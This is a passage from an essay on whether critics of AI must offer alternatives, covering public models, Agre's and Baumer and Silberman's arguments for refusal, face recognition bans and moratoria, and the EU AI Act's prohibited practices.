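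The usual reply is that public AI need not pursue the same goal. This reply is strong for models like Te Hiku's, which can satisfy their users by doing one task in one language. It is weaker for general assistants. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI system will want the most accurate one, and a public model's open training data will do little to make up for a missed diagnosis. Where only the leading models are good enough, a public body may do more for people as a customer that requires the developer to give notice of changes, accept outside tests and leave patients' records alone.

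Public developers can also adapt a model that a company has released. Singapore's SEA-LION, another of the models that Schneier and Sanders recommend, was first trained from scratch on Southeast Asian languages. Later versions build on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This gives Singapore better models for much less money, but the companies decided what their models learned, and they can stop releasing new ones.

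A public model can be worth building even if few people use it, because it lets researchers test what companies claim is impossible. AI companies have often argued that they cannot train good models if they must respect the wishes of everyone who publishes on the web. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, a Swiss group that included developers of Apertus, trained small models with and without the websites that had opted out. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but it harmed performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few publishers hold much of the best text. The result may not hold for the largest models, but it gives lawmakers an estimate from researchers with no product to sell. It suggests that lawmakers could protect most websites with little loss of performance and negotiate separately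 with the scientific publishers.

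## Refusing to build: must a critic offer an alternative?

The Swiss researchers could test what AI companies claim because they had a supercomputer and had already built models of their own. Most critics have neither, yet people still ask them what they would build instead. Those who ask this argue that the purpose of criticism is to change something. An organisation with a job to do will keep its present system until it has another one, so criticism without an alternative changes nothing. They also argue that critics should be the ones to say what would be better, since they have studied the faults.

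The demand that critics offer an alternative is open to doubt. A building inspector who finds a cracked beam can close the building without designing a new one. An organisation may also have managed well before it bought an AI system, in which case switching the system off is already a change. Some critics therefore defend refusal, a reasoned decision not to build, use or permit a system.

### Agre's three reasons

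Philip Agre faced the demand for an alternative in its simplest form when colleagues told him to prove his ideas by writing better programs. He later gave three reasons why he thought they were wrong.

One reason not to require critics to offer an alternative is that researchers need room to reflect on their field's methods and concepts. Reflection gives them better ways to judge each other's work and makes it legitimate to raise moral questions. Even someone who cares only about better programs should want this, because useful criticisms will go unpublished if every paper has to end with a working system.

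Agre's next reason is that AI researchers shift between the standards of science and engineering. A critic can fault a scientific theory for weak methods or a poor fit with the evidence, whereas an engineering method only has to be useful. AI researchers made claims about knowledge and learning, which sound scientific. When a critic objected that people do not learn that way, the researchers said their program showed learning in general, not human learning, but they kept comparing it with people. The only criticism they accepted was that another program did better on the same problem. The point still applies when a company reports a high score on a test of "reasoning". If a critic argues that the test measures something else, that is a scientific objection, and a higher score does not answer it.

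Finally, Agre argued that requiring critics to offer an alternative makes them state their disagreement in the language they dispute. In that language, he argued, even a program without plans, such as Pengi, can be described as executing plans.

The first two reasons show that criticism can be valuable without an alternative, but they don't show that it will change anything. The third goes a little too far, because anyone who examined Pengi could see that it had no world model. Agre himself wanted critics to stop expecting a clean break, not to give up building.

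The same demand is a convention in human-computer interaction, where Dourish (2006) noted that reports of fieldwork typically close with a section called "Implications for Design". A researcher who finds that a hospital has too few nurses, for example, is then under pressure to recommend an app. In a later book, quoted on the blog inkdroid (2017), Dourish and Bell reply that studies of this kind mainly offer designers a broader view of what technology might do and new questions to ask about it. *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, by Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers, describes how critical researchers have also adapted, tactically engaging with the field's dominant practices to get their work accepted.

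### When the answer is not to build

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman asked the field to treat a decision not to build a technology as a valuable result. The paper gives designers three questions to ask about a proposed technology. Silberman was a builder as well as a critic, and had created Turkopticon with Lilly Irani.

Could a low-tech or no-tech approach work equally well? For example, someone had suggested putting temperature sensors in gardens to show where tomatoes would grow best. Gardeners have worked this out without sensors for centuries, and a beginner can ask a neighbour, who also knows the local soil. Discarded sensors also become toxic waste.

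A technology may do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve. For example, churchgoers were hesitant about a handheld device for taking notes during services because using it might disturb the "inner stillness" of worship.

A critic can ask whether a proposed system solves the real problem or only a version that a computer can handle. A carbon calculator, for example, can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol one, but it leaves out battery disposal and does not encourage the user to consider a bicycle or ask why the area has so few buses.

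Suppose a school is considering cameras that infer from pupils' faces whether they are paying attention. The school can turn them down without proposing a better camera. A teacher can already check whether pupils are paying attention by asking a question. Watching every child all day seems worse than the daydreaming it would catch. The cameras would also replace the problem of whether pupils understand the lesson with the easier one of classifying their expressions.

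The question about low-tech approaches still requires an alternative, but the critic can propose help from a person, such as a neighbour or a teacher, instead of a technology. To answer the question about harm, the critic only has to compare life with and without the technology. Baumer and Silberman also suggest studying what happens when people remove a technology, which they call "extravention". They end by encouraging researchers to keep building, but to build fewer systems and choose them more carefully.

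Their questions do not help an engineer whose manager has already decided. ACM FAT*, a conference on fairness in computing, held a discussion of this problem in January 2020. In a one-page abstract, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) observe that engineers usually have no say in whether a project goes ahead. They ask how practitioners could justify a refusal to their superiors, who should make the decision, and what happens after a moratorium. They do not answer these questions in the abstract. The conference's programme page lists employees of Facebook, Google and OpenAI among the speakers (ACM FAT*, 2020), so the discussion was not limited to people outside the industry.

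### McQuillan's councils

Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, wants workers and communities to make the decision. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an essay adapted from his 2022 book *Resisting AI*, describes AI as a layered arrangement of technologies, institutions and ideologies. If he is right, a welfare office that replaces a biased program with a fairer one has changed only one layer, and may still treat claimants as suspects.

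In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, McQuillan calls for workers' councils, and people's councils outside the workplace, to curb harmful technology. Their members would start from what they know about how work really gets done, including the informal cooperation that managers rarely see, and ask difficult questions of anyone who wants to automate it. A review of *Resisting AI* describes the councils as nonbureaucratic popular assemblies and a starting point for direct democracy.

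McQuillan wants the councils to assert a view about other possible futures as well as refuse. His models include the Lucas Aerospace plan and the GKN axle factory in Florence. When a hedge fund wanted to close the factory, its workers occupied it, then raised money from the public to make cargo bikes and solar panels. He calls his wider aim "decomputing", which includes refusing to depend on large-scale computing infrastructure. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) adds that liberal efforts at digital sovereignty help "technofascism". By this argument, a government that buys chips to catch up with Silicon Valley would make the problem worse.

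McQuillan's proposal defines powers much less clearly than values. It leaves open how a people's council could stop a hospital from buying a program, and what happens if the patients want it and the nurses do not. German law provides a more precise, though less radical, model. If a workplace has an elected works council, the employer needs its agreement to introduce a device that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Works councils seldom use this power to block a system altogether. They more often negotiate an agreement on what the employer may record and who may see it, so the right to refuse helps to produce a specification for the system.

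### Face recognition after the companies withdrew

The question about moratoria was soon tested in practice. In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it. *Gender Shades* and the audit that followed it had given campaigners figures to use against all three companies.

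Congress did not pass such a law, and Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely. Police could still buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the web without asking the people in them. For anyone who objected to surveillance, Clearview's product was worse than the ones the large companies had withheld. In 2023, Clearview's founder told the BBC that American police had used it for nearly a million searches.

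The withdrawals were also narrower than they sounded. Microsoft said it had not been selling to American police departments anyway. IBM had promised to give up only "general-purpose" software. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a contract of about £55 million for a British government biometric system that would include face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise.

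In 2022 Microsoft went further and began to retire the features that guessed people's gender, age and emotions from their faces, including the function that *Gender Shades* had tested. It did not need to build a replacement, because few customers have a good reason to let a machine guess a stranger's gender. It made an exception for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people, who may want to know what others can see. Amazon continued to offer gender prediction, so Microsoft's decision did not remove the problem from the market.

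### City and state bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Its police relied instead on witnesses, officers who might know a suspect, and other kinds of surveillance, including several hundred new licence-plate readers in 2024. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which had its own restrictions, got around these rules by asking other agencies to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests, and said that none produced a match.

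An unrestricted police force would probably make far more than five requests in five years, so the ban seems to have greatly reduced the use of face recognition. It is harder to say whether the ban reduced surveillance overall, since cameras that read number plates can also be used to track people around a city.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 but allowed it again for serious crimes in 2022, after violence had risen. Politico found that police ran 15 searches in about a year. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. In 2025, the Washington Post revealed that a private camera network had also been sending officers live alerts when it recognised a wanted person. The city's rules did not allow this, and the private system had fewer safeguards than the official one. The police chief had suspended the alerts shortly before the report appeared.

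Virginia's ban on police face recognition led to specific requirements for its use. In 2021, the state barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval. A 2022 law let them use it again for listed purposes, but only with software that had scored at least 98% in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Under that law, a match cannot serve as probable cause for an arrest, and police may not use the software to track people live in public. These rules partly met objections about unequal errors and wrongful arrests, but the law ended the ban for those who opposed any police use of face recognition.

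### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act contains a longer list of refusals, and has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, to score people's social behaviour and treat them unfairly as a result, or to predict from a person's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime. The Act also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web or security cameras, and deducing traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the cameras used to detect daydreaming would almost certainly be illegal.

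The eighth prohibition covers live face recognition by police in public places, but a country may let police use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. Critics who wanted a complete ban can reasonably say that this provision sets rules for using the technology instead of prohibiting it.

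Police may also search recorded footage, which the Act classes as high-risk but does not forbid. The rules for high-risk biometric systems were due to apply in August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them until December 2027. For now, a police force that cannot use the software on a live crowd can use it on a recording of that crowd, subject to data protection law but without the Act's additional safeguards.

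The amending law also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps that undress someone in a photograph. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the European Commission's original proposal. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* links the change to a period when European, British and Irish regulators opened investigations into sexualised images from tools such as X's Grok.

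These prohibitions come close to specifying a design. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets companies develop the general ability to generate images but bars them from selling a system intended for the forbidden material. It also bars them from selling one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless they have taken adequate measures to prevent this. The regulation suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of misuse. If a system is meant to make intimate images lawfully, its provider must have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

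An engineer could start work from this list, which is more than many constructive critics provide. Apps made only for undressing people have to leave the European market, while general image generators can stay with better safeguards. As with the factory reforms of the 1840s, engineers have to redesign because lawmakers have ruled something out. But the regulation's standard for safeguards depends partly on the "state of the art", so developers' progress will influence how strict it is. The prohibitions are also only days old, and nobody can yet say whether they will reduce the number of victims.

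### What critics of refusal reply

Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, accept that researchers should sometimes refuse to work on a technology, but warn that uncritical voices may then dominate the discussion. They suggest that researchers stay involved by examining the industry's assumptions, publicising serious risks, or moving their work to neglected topics.

Google's experience supports the warning. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the project, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The employees kept their work out of a weapons programme for several years, which may have been reason enough to refuse, but they did not stop the programme.

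Refusal can also mean giving up benefits. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues have compared American cities with and without police face recognition. In 2022, they reported that its use was associated with larger racial disparities in arrests, but in 2024 they linked its adoption to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that buy the technology differ from others in many ways, so neither result is conclusive. But a council considering a ban should take both seriously, since a ban might harm people who live with violence.

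Critics who refuse AI as a whole have much more to give up. McQuillan writes that AI produces "fake text and fake knowledge", even when its answers look correct. The claim was already doubtful when he wrote it, and it cannot be true of a proof that a computer has checked line by line. His objections to the industry's power and its energy use do not depend on this claim, and his case would be stronger without it.

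He also tends to treat AI as one fixed thing, the habit Morozov criticised in both realists and refuseniks. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023), in their review *Resisting AI*, find that the book lacks the detailed technical analysis needed to support its claims about social effects. This detail matters because a speech recogniser controlled by a Māori radio station and a program that ranks welfare claimants have little in common beyond some mathematics. McQuillan can answer that he is attacking AI "as we know it" and welcomes technology that helps people live well together. But then his councils would have to judge each system separately, and would need the technical knowledge to do so.

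*A People's AI* (2026) objects to seeing people only as agents of resistance. Many who resist would agree. *The AI Resist List*, which supports people mobilising against the large AI companies, comes from researchers, journalists and scholars who say they have also built and documented radical alternatives. Mitra likewise lists both refusal and building countertechnologies as methods of critical research. Te Hiku Media did both when it declined to sell its recordings and used them to train its own models.

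### When refusal works

A refusal can satisfy the four questions asked of every alternative, though building and using it mean something different. It has to state what it rules out clearly enough for a purchasing officer or an engineer to apply it, as San Francisco's ban did and IBM's phrase "general-purpose" did not. Someone with the power to enforce the refusal then has to put it into a law, a contract or the software itself. People also have to keep to it when doing so is inconvenient, which is when police are most likely to ask a neighbouring force to use the banned technology for them.

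Whether refusing a system reduces the original problem depends largely on what replaces it. Refusal is likely to help if the job was not worth doing, like guessing strangers' genders, or if people already do it well enough, like a teacher who notices that a class is lost. It is unlikely to help if demand remains and another supplier can meet it. Police will always want to identify suspects, so a ban on face recognition also has to cover searches by other agencies and private camera networks, and the city has to check what its police use instead.

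Not every critic has to design an alternative. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. Williams did not have to propose better software before he could object. He sued the city, and in the 2024 settlement it agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone on the basis of a face recognition match alone. A city council that bans the software is in a different position, because its residents can fairly ask how the police will investigate thefts without it.
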